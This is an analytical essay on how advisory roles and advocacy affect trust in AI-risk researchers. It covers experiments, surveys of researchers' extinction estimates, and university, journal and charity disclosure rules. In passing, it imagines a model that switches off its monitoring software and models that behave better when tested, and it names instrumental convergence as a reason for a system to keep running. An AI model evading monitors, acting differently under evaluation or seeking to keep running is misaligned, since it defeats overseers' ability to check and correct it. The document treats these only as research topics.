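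### Taking sides in an election

In October 2020 the scientific journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden for president. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) reports an experiment run the following summer with 4,260 Americans. Half were shown a summary of the endorsement, and the other half read about the journal's new page design. The analysis covers the 3,885 who supported either Biden or Donald Trump.

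Trump supporters who read about the endorsement rated Nature 0.85 standard deviations lower for being well informed and 0.63 lower for being unbiased. The first drop is larger than any that the arrest produced, and the second is about the same as the drop in the arrested activist's rating for expertise. Biden supporters' opinion of the journal hardly improved. Zhang then offered everyone a choice of articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants of COVID-19. Among Trump supporters, 37.1% of those who had read about the page design asked for Nature's article, compared with about 23% of those who had read about the endorsement. Their low ratings seem to have been sincere, because theyFgave up information that might have protected them.

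Nature's endorsement reduced trust most among Trump supporters who had not expected it. They lost two to three times as much trust as those who were already certain that Nature had endorsed someone. But those who already knew may have lost their trust in Nature before the experiment began, so the difference is not necessarily a reason for scientists to declare their politics early so that nobody feels tricked later.

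Zhang studied a famous journal's endorsement of a political candidate, which is very different from one scientist supporting a safety law. His result is a closer guide to what might happen if an existential-risk organisation endorsed a party. Even advisers who had said nothing themselves might then lose the trust of the other party's supporters.

### The field, the policy and the scientist's colleagues

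Trust in a whole field seems to change less than trust in the speaker. Kotcher's team found that Wilson's posts had no noticeable effect on trust in climate scientists in general. In Zhang's experiment, Trump supporters' opinion of American scientists fell by 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations on the same two questions, which was between 15% and 25% of the fall for Nature. The arrested activist lowered trust in other scientists working on the same problem from 5.52 to 5.13 out of 7. Almost all of this drop came from people who did not call themselves activists.

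These small losses matter because colleagues who never chose to campaign share them. They may also add up, because real audiences hear from many scientists over many years, while no participant read about more than one campaigning scientist or one endorsement. But participants in the activism study answered the question about the field immediately after reading about an arrest, and they may have forgotten the arrest by the following week.

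These experiments give little sign that scientists who accept some loss of trust would help their campaign succeed. Nature's endorsement did not noticeably change opinions of Biden or Trump. Professor Wilson's expressions of hope or fear did not make readers think climate change was more dangerous. People who read about the arrested scientist were less inclined to save energy or buy greener products, rating their intention at 6.31 out of 10, compared with 6.99. Thürmer and colleagues also describe a large experiment on protests against oil and gas drilling, in which scientists' support did little to increase backing for climate policies.

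However, buying greener products differs from supporting a law, and campaigns can work without persuading the people who read about them. A protest may get a subject into the news or put pressure on a minister even if most voters dislike the protesters. Experiments that only record how individual readers react cannot measure these effects, or the benefit to an organisation of an adviser whose name helps it get a meeting with a minister.

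The experiments also provide little evidence about how advocacy affects scientists' standing with colleagues, which many scientists worry about most. All the participants were members of the public, and van Eck and van der Meer recommend repeating their study with scientists. Surveys of scientists suggest that open disapproval may be uncommon. In one that Thürmer and colleagues cite, scientists generally had positive attitudes to environmental activism, and only about 10% worried that protesting might conflict with their role as scientists. But one hostile senior professor on a hiring committee can keep a young researcher from getting a job, even if the other nine members admire what she does.

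### What Americans think of AI scientists

None of these experiments involved an AI researcher or mentioned a seat on an advisory board. The closest evidence is *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025), which compares how Americans see scientists in different fields. A national panel answered the same 13 questions about climate scientists in November 2023 and about AI scientists in February 2024 and February 2025. The last survey had 1,716 respondents.

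Americans rated AI scientists below climate scientists on most questions in 2025. On a scale from 1 to 5, AI scientists scored lower for being trustworthy (2.97 against 3.62), being unbiased (2.79 against 3.31) and sharing respondents' values (2.67 against 3.31). Their lowest score, 2.33, was on the question about unintended consequences, which suggests that people worried about the accidental effects of their work. The gap in competence was much smaller (3.65 against 3.83), so Americans apparently had fewer doubts about AI scientists' ability than about whether they should be doing this work.

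Politics made much less difference to opinions of AI scientists than to opinions of climate scientists. Liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did, but rated AI scientists only 0.28 points higher in 2025. That year, political ideology explained about 2% of the variation in opinions of AI scientists, compared with 31% for climate scientists. Walter and colleagues wrote that AI had not become politicised in the United States, at least so far.

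Their survey did not separate AI scientists who build products from those who warn about them, so it can't show whether giving warnings affects a researcher's popularity. It is also out of date for such a fast-changing subject. David Sacks made his allegations against AI safety advocates eight months after the last survey. If conservatives have since come to see warnings about AI as a liberal cause, the political gap may have grown.

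### How far the climate results carry over

The finding most likely to carry over to AI is that people react to the particular proposal, since there is no obvious reason why this would be true of flu jabs and nuclear power but not of AI laws. An AI researcher who wants to know how much credibility she would lose by backing a proposal should therefore find out how popular it is, and with whom. A weak political divide would also help her, because the loss of trust in Zhang's experiment was among the opposing party's supporters.

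The results of the climate experiments may not apply to AI researchers, because people trust AI researchers less to begin with. A climate scientist who scores 5.65 out of 7 for competence can lose a fifth of a point without much harm. If half the audience already distrusts a researcher, that researcher may have less credibility to lose, or a small loss may be enough to make people stop listening. The climate experiments cannot show which is more likely.

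Unlike climate scientists, AI researchers also help to build what they warn about. This could increase their credibility. Beall and colleagues cite earlier research in which people trusted speakers more if they seemed to be arguing against their own interests. Hinton seemed to do this when he left Google. But people who think talk of extinction is company hype will see the same warning as self-promotion, a motive associated with lower ratings for Dr Wilson on all four topics.

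The experiments also gave Dr Wilson no opponent, which Beall and colleagues say made them less realistic. An AI researcher who warns of extinction on television will probably face someone as eminent as LeCun who thinks she is wrong. If the presenter then mentions that she advises a campaign group, the audience has an easy reason to side with her opponent. The affiliation could therefore damage her credibility considerably in a debate, even if it would do no damage in a friendly interview.

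Advisory roles also differ from the advocacy in these experiments because audiences often don't know about them, as with the three CSER advisers who wrote in *The Independent* in 2014. If people learn of such a role later, their reaction may depend on what they expected of the scientist. Beall and colleagues describe an experiment in which Rabinovich, Morton and Birney led some people to believe that climate scientists mostly want to persuade the public, and led others to believe that they mostly want to inform it. A persuasive message raised trust among people who expected persuasion and lowered it among those who expected information. On that evidence, an adviser to a campaign group should mention the role before speaking.

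Disclosure may itself reduce trust, though. In *Values in environmental research*, participants read about a scientist who had studied whether BPA, a chemical used in plastics, was harmful. In some versions, the scientist openly said that he valued public health. This lowered trust only among participants who also put public health first and who read that he had found BPA harmful. They may have suspected that he had found what he wanted to, even though they shared his values. An AI researcher who advises a centre on extinction risk and then reports that a model is dangerous could raise the same suspicion among people who agree with her.

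### An experiment on advisers

Researchers could test this directly by showing participants the same news report, in which a university researcher finds that an AI model sometimes switches off the software monitoring it, and varying only her outside role and her message. Her biography would list no outside role or describe her as an unpaid adviser to a university centre on extinction risk, a group campaigning to halt AI development, or an AI company. She would report only the finding, add a warning about catastrophe, or add both the warning and a call for licences. Four roles and three messages make 12 groups. The study would need about 700 people in each group, or 8,400 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations between any two groups.

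Half of those who read about an adviser would learn of her role from the biography. The others would rate her first, then read a second article revealing the role and rate her again. If she lost trust only when the role was revealed later, the remedy would be to disclose it at the start. If she lost as much either way, a scientist would have to decide whether the role was worth the lost trust. The comparison with an AI company's adviser also matters, because a campaign group's adviser might be trusted less than an independent researcher but more than someone who advises the industry.

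Participants would answer separate questions about the researcher, about AI researchers in general and about licences. As in Zhang's experiment, they should also make a real choice, such as whether to read the researcher's safety guide. Some would see a reply from a sceptic, and a follow-up with all participants a month later would test whether any effect had lasted.

Measuring her standing with colleagues would need a second experiment. AI researchers would read a summary of the same paper, and half would be told about the author's advisory role. They would then say whether they would accept the paper for a conference or hire its author. This experiment would probably be harder to run, because AI researchers are busy and many would guess its purpose.

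We can't learn much about Hinton or Bengio from how people rate an invented researcher, because many people already have an opinion of both men. A better method for famous scientists would be to ask a large panel every few months how much they trust each scientist on a list, and then see what happens to the ratings when a scientist on the list joins a campaign.

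## Does affiliation explain who is worried?

People who trust a scientist less because she advises an existential-risk organisation usually suspect that the role affects her beliefs. Critics suggest several ways it could: donors support researchers who worry about extinction, young people can build careers on that worry, and AI companies may want governments to think their products are too dangerous for smaller rivals to make.

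If affiliation explains why researchers worry, those without ties to these organisations or companies should worry much less than those with ties, and people should start worrying only after they join. Their views should also change when their interests change, although critics disagree about the direction. Employees who resign should become less worried if the warnings are company marketing, but more worried if owning shares had made them complacent.

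### The AI Impacts survey

The best evidence about researchers in general comes from AI Impacts, which has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, the team emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at five leading conferences or in one leading journal. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake.

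Each respondent answered one of three versions of the main question, all about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One version covers AI advances of any kind, and another covers people failing to control AI. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists a third, which is limited to the next 100 years.

The median answer to the version about advances of any kind was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Many were much less worried. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that the 25th percentile was only 1%, and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. (Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored his post.)

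Most respondents (72%) wanted more research on AI safety, but they disagreed about slowing down. Asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The attack on Hugging Face may have changed some minds, but the newer survey may also have reached different people or asked a different question.

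AI Impacts acknowledges that respondents may have put little of their probability on literal extinction and most of it on disempowerment, so it would be wrong to report that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction. More respondents had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information (some 83%) than about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals (46%).

### Who runs the survey and who answers it

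Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, is not a neutral outsider. Open Philanthropy has funded the project, and when Grace tested different invitations in 2022, she could cite affiliations including MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. The FAQ includes the objection that she might want to please her funders, but doesn't name them.

She replies that money for such work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. This is not very reassuring, because the money may be easy to find because donors like this kind of survey. She also points out that much of the money goes to paying respondents $50 each, to persuade people with all sorts of views to take part. That is a better answer, since someone who wanted a biased sample would not spend about $100,000 making it more representative. The best safeguard is that AI Impacts publishes its questions and has released a reanalysis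 of the 2023 data with the code.

The low response rate is a bigger problem. A reader commenting on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, objected that researchers who aren't concerned about AI risk may not have opened the survey. If researchers who put the danger at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be about 34%, not 51%. If they were three times as likely, it would be about 26%, which is still a large minority.

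AI Impacts has some evidence that the bias is smaller than this. Its invitations do not mention risk, and in 2023 about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit because of the questions about extinction. More importantly, respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of machines smarter than people gave a median of 5%, the same as the whole group. These respondents seem unlikely to have taken part to spread alarm.

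The wording of the questions may matter more than who replied. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards alarm. A separate study by Ezra Karger and colleagues found that people gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower after they saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that someone who believed in a one-in-a-million chance would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. That seems right for most people, but such a large effect is a reason to trust the exact numbers less than the finding that many researchers take the danger seriously.

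### Researchers with and without ties

In the 2023 survey, the median answer was at least 5% among both university and industry respondents, which counts against the idea that only company employees worry. The survey is not a good test of views at the leading companies, though, because these companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to survey, so their staff are probably under-represented.

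People with close ties to the field seem to worry more. In 2021 a MIRI employee surveyed people who worked on long-term risks from AI. A commenter on *existential risk from ai survey results* noted that the respondents' estimates were well above those in three earlier anonymous surveys, one of them by AI Impacts. The employee warned in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* that respondents might have wanted to please him, since they knew he thought the risk was high.

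Affiliated people do worry more, as critics say, but affiliation does not account for most of the concern. Few of the thousands of researchers in the AI Impacts surveys can have had a seat on an advisory board or a grant from an existential-risk donor, yet the typical respondent put the risk well above zero.

For *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field looked for another explanation by asking 111 AI experts how familiar they were with AI safety ideas and how they reacted to common arguments. The experts fell into two broad groups, those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep running. The least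 worried experts were the least familiar with AI safety ideas.

Sceptics' doubts may not come from a lack of reading about AI safety. Researchers who already worry are more likely to read about it, and the people who teach them the vocabulary often share their worries. The AI Impacts data also suggest a weaker link between familiarity and worry, since respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave only somewhat higher estimates of the risk than the rest.

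Field also asked when people should build artificial general intelligence, with answers ranging from "never" to "as fast as possible". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reprints a chart of the answers by career. Such a chart can show that careers and opinions are correlated, but not that careers shape opinions, because many people choose their careers based on their opinions.

### Scott Alexander's reply to the theory of a corporate plot

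A popular explanation of the companies' warnings is regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. In this account, companies exaggerate the danger so that governments will let only a few large, well-connected firms build advanced AI. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, called this and similar stories "clearly false" in October 2026. He argued that experts outside the big companies are just as concerned as those inside, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such plots would be incredibly stupid.

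His first claim is mostly right but overstated. He relies on the AI Impacts survey, which shows widespread concern among academics but cannot show that they are "just as concerned" as people at OpenAI or Anthropic. He also says that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton had spent ten years at Google. Most of his other examples are people who left companies and then raised the alarm. Some independent experts are unconvinced. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, who objects that nobody can prove or disprove the predictions, and Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who doubts that an AI system could easily turn a design for a deadly virus into a real one.

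The evidence for Alexander's second claim is better. Dario Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Elon Musk is a weaker example. Alexander says that Musk first warned about AI in 2014, before he had any AI business ventures, but by that October, when Musk compared AI to summoning a demon, he had invested in two AI companies, DeepMind and Vicarious. Musk said he invested to keep an eye on the technology.

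Researchers in the wider field were also worried early. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first AI Impacts survey, from 2016, in which researchers gave a median probability of 5% to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, from machines that could outperform people at every task. OpenAI was then less than a year old, and funders had not yet made most of the large grants for AI safety. The share of researchers who wanted the field to give safety research more priority rose from 47% in 2016 to 68% in a later survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). This rise is harder to interpret, because both AI and the money for AI safety grew over the same period.

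Alexander's third claim is the weakest, because regulatory capture does not require a plot. The economist Bruce Yandle observed that laws against selling alcohol on Sundays suited both Baptists, who sincerely disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers, who made money by selling illegally while the shops were shut. An AI executive can be both, because he may sincerely believe that AI could kill everyone and also notice that the safety rules he favours would be expensive for a smaller competitor.

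### Gaining or losing a stake

Some people who work at AI companies appear to be as worried as those who have left. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he said that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed, and put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave a figure of at least 10% in one of the video testimonials that The Standard reported.

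These cases don't fit the marketing theory, since Coxon kept warning after he had lost any reason to promote Anthropic. They also don't fit the theory that shares make people complacent, unless Hubinger would have been even more worried without his. But newspapers report on people who speak out, and an employee who joined a company because he was frightened has no reason to announce that his fear gradually went away. To find such people, researchers would need to ask the same employees the same questions every year, including after they leave.

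A stake in a company may affect what people think should be done about the danger more than whether they believe in it. According to Alexander, Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Kokotajlo told Reuters that senior people at the companies had "convinced themselves that they are the good guys" and believed that stopping alone would make things worse. Geoffrey Irving thought that the companies exaggerated how much they needed to coordinate, and that they could simply stop. If Kokotajlo and Irving are right, the executives sincerely believe in the danger, but their interests have affected their belief that their own company should keep building.

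Sincerity therefore does not rule out bias. People whose interests affect their judgement usually don't realise it, unlike people who lie for money. Bengio was not lying in the years when he played down the risks, and a researcher whose friends and salary depend on the danger being real could make the opposite mistake just as honestly. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) reject the idea that safety research is a scheme to collect money, because humanity would be better off if safety turned out to be easy and all the safety researchers lost their jobs. That is true, but most people would still find it unpleasant to conclude that their own job was unnecessary.

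### What money does to medical research

Medical researchers have measured the effect of funding for decades. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined studies that compared drug and device trials paid for by manufacturers with trials that had other funders. The manufacturers' trials were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Standard checks of the quality of the trials' design did not explain the difference.

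Selective publication can cause such a gap. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the published trials of 12 antidepressants with the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which receives the results whether or not a company publishes them. The FDA had judged 38 of 74 trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36 trials, 22 never appeared and 11 appeared in a form that made them look positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA had judged 51% positive.

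Similar distortions could affect research on AI risk, since laboratories and non-profits choose which of their tests to publish. But we can infer almost nothing about estimates of extinction from the figure of 1.27. Turner could compare the trial results that companies published with what the regulator knew, whereas there are no known correct answers to compare with estimates of extinction. The funders' interests are also less simple. A drug company sells more of a drug when a trial goes well, but Jaan Tallinn, who invested in Anthropic and funds existential-risk organisations, could lose money if governments acted on the warnings.

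Even in medicine, bias may not explain the whole gap. Companies may sponsor trials of the drugs that already look most promising, and those trials would succeed more often even if the money influenced nobody.

### Selection and influence

Existential-risk organisations also choose whom to support, and they prefer people who care about their subject. Suppose 200 researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% on average. An organisation recruits 20 of them, who average 40%, so the remaining 180 must average about 6.7%. A survey the next day would show members giving estimates six times as high as everyone else's, even though nobody had changed their mind.

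A public event can attract a similarly unrepresentative group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard whose median estimate was about 50%, compared with 5% among researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The audience gave its estimates before the event began, so the speakers cannot have caused the gap. The study lists other possible reasons besides who attended, including changes to the question and two more years of progress in AI.

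Researchers can also create this problem when they choose whom to study. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 of the 182 people its team invited. Ten of them came through recommendations from earlier interviewees or contacts from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The team asked for names of people who might disagree, which helps, but people mostly recommend those they know.

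Joining may then strengthen the beliefs that led people to join. Suppose the 20 recruits' average estimate rises from 40% to 50% over the following year. Their new colleagues may have persuaded them, or they may have been reacting to the same news as everyone else. If the 180 outsiders' average rose by 8 points in the same year, membership might explain only 2 points of the recruits' 10-point rise. Even this comparison could mislead, because people who are already worried may react more strongly to bad news.

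The best way to separate selection from influence would be a lottery. Fellowship programmes often have more good applicants than places, so a programme could accept its clear favourites, reject the weakest applicants and choose at random among the rest. An outside team would ask everyone in the lottery for their risk estimates before the draw, and again one and three years later, without showing the programme anyone's answers. Because the draw was random, the winners and losers would start out equally worried on average. If the two groups' average estimates still matched after three years, selection would explain the high estimates among fellows. If the winners' average had risen more, the fellowship would have influenced them.

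Such a study would need about 250 winners and 250 losers to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points, if individual estimates had a standard deviation of 20 points. Adjusting for each person's first answer could roughly halve those numbers, but most programmes would still need to combine several years of applicants. The team would also have to follow the losers, some of whom would find a similar fellowship elsewhere, which would reduce the measured difference. Organisations could not fill advisory board seats by lottery, so the results would apply best to people early in their careers.

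If the winners became more worried, critics would attribute the change to indoctrination, while the programme's organisers would attribute it to education. The outside team could test this by also asking everyone to forecast events within the next year, such as whether a new model would break out of a particular kind of test. Winners who became both more worried and better at forecasting would probably have learned something about AI. If they became more worried but forecast no better than the losers, indoctrination would look more likely.

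## What the written rules require of a scientist who advises or campaigns

Universities, funders and journals write their rules without knowing how much an advisory role changes a scientist's views, because nobody has yet assigned such roles by lottery to find out. They mostly ask scientists to disclose outside roles and leave someone else to decide whether those roles matter.

An invented example shows how the rules work. Professor Hale studies AI safety and holds an unpaid seat on the advisory board of an American charity that campaigns on extinction risk. She publishes a paper showing that AI models behave better when they detect a test. A few months later, the charity cites the paper in its campaign for a bill in Congress that would require licences for the largest models.

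The main rules don't forbid any of this. Hale would probably have to tell her university about the seat, and some journals would expect her to disclose it too. But no general rule requires the charity to tell the public that one of its advisers wrote the paper.

### Universities

At the University of Cambridge, staff have a conflict of interest if their duties to the university conflict, or "may possibly conflict", with a personal, financial or other interest. Non-financial interests count, including anything that would help a person's career. Staff must disclose a conflict in writing to the head of their department or centre, who records it and decides what to do. Often a record is enough, but the head may ask the person to stay out of a decision, publish a notice of the interest or, in extreme cases, resign from one of the conflicting positions.

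It is less clear whether Hale's seat would be a conflict. The University of Cambridge's *University-wide Conflict of Interest Policy* is mainly about decisions that people make on the university's behalf, such as whom to hire or which research money to accept. One of its examples is a staff member who is a trustee of a charity that often works with universities but has no current link to Cambridge. The policy calls this a potential conflict, which only heads of departments and members of central committees have to declare. On a strict reading, Hale could wait to declare her seat until the charity offered her department a grant, or until she had to interview one of its employees for a job.

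The University of Cambridge's *FAQ for individuals in institutions about declaring conflicts of interests* sets a much lower threshold for declaring an interest. It tells staff to declare one if there is "any risk that others might conceivably think" it clouded their judgement, or if they are in doubt. It also asks whether they have a personal reason for wanting a particular outcome, as almost anyone who cares about their research does. A cautious professor would therefore declare her interest, but readers of her paper would not see the declaration, because Cambridge keeps declarations confidential as far as the law allows and publishes only those of its governing council.

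The policy also covers outsiders who sit on university committees "or equivalent bodies". If CSER's advisory board counts as an equivalent body, an adviser who works elsewhere must declare conflicts to Cambridge as well as to their own employer.

Other British universities have different rules for unpaid roles. The University of East London, in its *Declarations of Interest Policy*, asks staff to declare all external activities, "whether paid or unpaid". Under the University of Reading's *Conflict Declaration of Interests Guidance* (2025), staff need not declare membership of a charity or political party, but they must declare a position of authority in one linked to the university. An adviser who only makes recommendations could reasonably say she has no authority.

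If Hale worked at Berkeley, she would come under the University of California's system-wide policy on conflicts of commitment, which arise when outside work interferes with a professor's duties to the university. According to UCLA's *2025-26 Annual Conflict of Commitment Memo (APM 025)*, the policy sorts outside professional work, paid or unpaid, into three categories. Professors need approval before they found a company or take an executive job. They can work as consultants or sit on a board of directors without approval, but they must report it every year. They don't have to report reviewing papers or giving talks at university conferences.

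The memo doesn't mention advisory boards, but the University of California's *Second Systemwide Review of Proposed Revisions to Academic Personnel Manual Section 025* (2022), a draft of the present policy, defined consulting to include unpaid professional advice that furthers an outside body's interests. Hale's seat fits this definition well, so she should probably report it. The time she spent on it would then count towards the limit of 39 or 48 days a year in UC Santa Cruz's *Campus Academic Personnel Manual*. She might argue instead that the board is like the "government or professional panels" that UC San Diego says professors need not report.

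According to the University of California's *New Clarifications and Policy Revisions*, professors have needed approval since July 2024 for honorary, visiting or other appointments at outside universities and research institutes, even unpaid ones, unless their campus has an agreement with the institution. If an advisory seat counts as an appointment, a Berkeley professor would need permission to join the board of CSER, a university research centre, but not the board of a charity that campaigns to halt AI development.

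The rule's history helps explain this odd result. According to the University of California's *Issuance of Revisions to Academic Personnel Manual Section 025* (2023), the university revised its policy after an audit of foreign influence on research, not because of concerns about advocacy. Many commenters on the first draft said that it would undermine academic freedom and that it confused conflicts of interest with conflicts of commitment. The final version dropped a plan to require approval for some outside activities unrelated to a professor's expertise.

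Berkeley Lab's *Requirements and Policies Manual* has a clearer rule. It covers staff at a national laboratory next to the Berkeley campus and lists "science advisory boards" among the outside activities that need approval.

### Speaking in public

Suppose Hale now writes a newspaper article supporting the bill. The American Association of University Professors, which defends academic freedom, has held since 1940 that universities should not censor or discipline professors when they speak as citizens. In return, professors should be accurate, show restraint and "make every effort to indicate that they are not speaking for the institution". In 1964 the association added that a university may not dismiss a professor for such opinions unless they clearly show that she is unfit for her job. These principles bind a university only if it has adopted them, as many American universities have.

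The Association's principle protects Hale's right to campaign, but it doesn't require her to mention the charity. If she wrote that the views were her own and not Berkeley's, readers would still not know that she advises the group behind the campaign.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional society for computer scientists, comes closer to asking for this. Its 2018 code of ethics says members should be "forthright" about circumstances that might lead to real or perceived conflicts of interest. It also requires computing professionals to report signs of risks that might cause harm, so the code supports both Hale's decision to warn people and the case for disclosing her role. But it doesn't explain what being forthright involves, and because ACM membership is voluntary, the most serious penalty, expulsion, has limited force.

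The rule is more specific if Hale testifies before a committee of the US House of Representatives. Since 2021, the House has asked witnesses from outside government whether they are directors, officers or advisers of any organisation with an interest in the subject. Committees publish the answers. This rule does not apply to newspaper articles, open letters or private meetings with politicians.

### Funders, conferences and journals

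Rules about research are often stricter, but most of them concern money. The US Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health, requires researchers it funds to tell their universities about significant financial interests related to their work. Under rules it adopted in 2011, payments of more than $5,000 from one organisation over the previous year count as significant. The university must then decide whether the interest could directly and significantly affect the research. Hale would come under these rules only if she had or applied for a grant from the Service, perhaps to study AI in hospitals, and even then her unpaid seat would not count.

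The National Science Foundation, which is more likely to fund a computer scientist, defines a significant financial interest as "anything of monetary value", with some exceptions, according to UC Santa Cruz's guidance for its staff. An unpaid seat has no monetary value, although it may bring Hale invitations and contacts that do.

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, requires authors to declare who funded the work and any "related financial activities" outside it. If Hale presented her paper there, she would not have to declare the seat. Authors add the statement only to the final version of the paper, because reviewers are not supposed to know who wrote it. Reviewers therefore cannot take even financial interests into account, so the statement mainly helps readers.

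Nature's policy is the clearest about Hale's position. The journal asks authors to declare financial and non-financial interests that could affect their objectivity or appear to do so. Its examples include "unpaid membership in an advocacy or lobbying organization". Hale should therefore declare her seat, and Nature would print the declaration with the paper. Many medical journals use a form on which authors disclose advisory board seats and leadership roles in advocacy groups, "paid or unpaid", from the previous three years. Rules differ even among respected venues, so whether readers learn about Hale's role could depend on where she publishes.

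### Limits on the charity

American tax law allows charities to lobby as long as lobbying is not a substantial part of what they do. Since "substantial" is vague, a charity can choose instead to have a limit based on its spending. The limit is 20% of its first $500,000 of charitable spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, with a maximum of $1 million. If Hale's charity spends $2 million a year, its limit is $100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $25,000, or $250,000. It may spend no more than a quarter of this, $62,500, on urging the public to contact politicians. It may never support or oppose a candidate for office.

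The scale counts only what the charity spends, so an unpaid adviser is very useful. If Hale visits ten senators in her own time and pays her own fares, her visits don't count towards the $250,000. Charities that want to lobby more can set up a separate organisation whose donors get no tax deduction, as the Center for AI Safety has done.

In England and Wales, a charity may campaign for a change in the law if this supports its charitable purpose, such as protecting human life. It may not exist for a political purpose or support a political party. The Charity Commission, the regulator, warns trustees not to let political activity become the charity's only continuing activity. The University of Cambridge is a charity, so these principles apply to CSER, which is part of it.

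Both countries' rules restrict the organisation but not Hale. They also allow the charity to quote her published paper as it would any other evidence. In the United States, this could change if the charity had paid for the paper and the paper expressed a view on the bill, because some of the cost might then count as lobbying.

### What Hale must disclose

The table assumes that Hale has no financial interest in the charity.

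| Rule | What she must do about the seat | Who finds out | What the rule doesn't require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | Declare it if it could reasonably seem to affect her university duties | Head of department | Telling readers of the paper |
| University of California | Probably report it once a year | Department chair or dean | Telling readers of the paper |
| American Association of University Professors | Make clear that she does not speak for her university | Her audience | Mentioning the charity |
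| ACM | Be open about real or perceived conflicts | The code does not specify | Any particular form of disclosure |
| US House of Representatives | List it if she testifies | The committee and the public | Disclosure in articles or private meetings |
| US Public Health Service | Nothing | Nobody | Disclosing unpaid roles |
| NeurIPS | Nothing | Nobody | Disclosing unpaid roles |
| Nature | Declare it if it could seem to affect her objectivity | Editors and readers | A new notice when the charity cites the paper |
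| Charity law | Nothing | Nobody | Telling the public that an adviser wrote the paper |

The biggest gap in the rules concerns the charity's campaign. A senator's assistant who reads its briefing will see a professor's peer-reviewed paper and may take it for independent support. If the charity employs lobbyists, federal law may require it to report which bills they worked on and how much it spent, but not who wrote the research it cites. The charity could avoid misleading readers by adding "one of our advisers" after Hale's name.

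### A fee, a grant or shares

If the charity started to pay Hale $6,000 a year, the fee would exceed the Public Health Service's threshold. She would have to tell her university about it if she had a grant from the Service and the fee related to her university work. NeurIPS would also expect her to declare it. At the University of California, she would still report the role once a year, because the university's policy covers both paid and unpaid work.

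The Public Health Service makes an exception for income from advising an American university or a research institute affiliated with one. If such an institute paid Hale $6,000 to sit on its advisory board, she would not have to disclose the payment, even if the institute studied extinction risk and supported the same bill.

Now suppose the charity pays the scientist no fee but gives her laboratory $200,000. The Public Health Service would not treat this as her personal financial interest, because the money goes to the university. The grant may still matter more to her than a $6,000 fee, since it could pay for a researcher whose job depends on the charity's goodwill. NeurIPS and Nature would expect her to name the charity as a funder if it paid for the paper.

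California has a stricter rule. When a private body, including many charities, funds research, the scientist leading the project must disclose her interests in the funder. According to UCLA's *Financial Interest Disclosure Requirements* (2021), these include income of $500 or more, investments of $2,000 or more and positions such as director, trustee or consultant, "paid or unpaid". Hale's seat may well count as a consultant's position, so a grant to her laboratory could require her to disclose a role that NeurIPS did not require her to disclose. UCSF's *Disclosing a Financial Conflict of Interest in Research* adds that the university cannot accept the money until a committee has reviewed any interest she reports. The rule also covers some gifts from donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money should go. But the University of California's *Conflict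 of interest* refers to a list of exempt funders, so whether the rule applies depends on which charity gives the grant.

The charity might instead lend equipment to her laboratory or pay a student to work there. The University of California counts such help as payment for outside work if the charity expects something in return, such as her advice, but not if it is a gift with no conditions.

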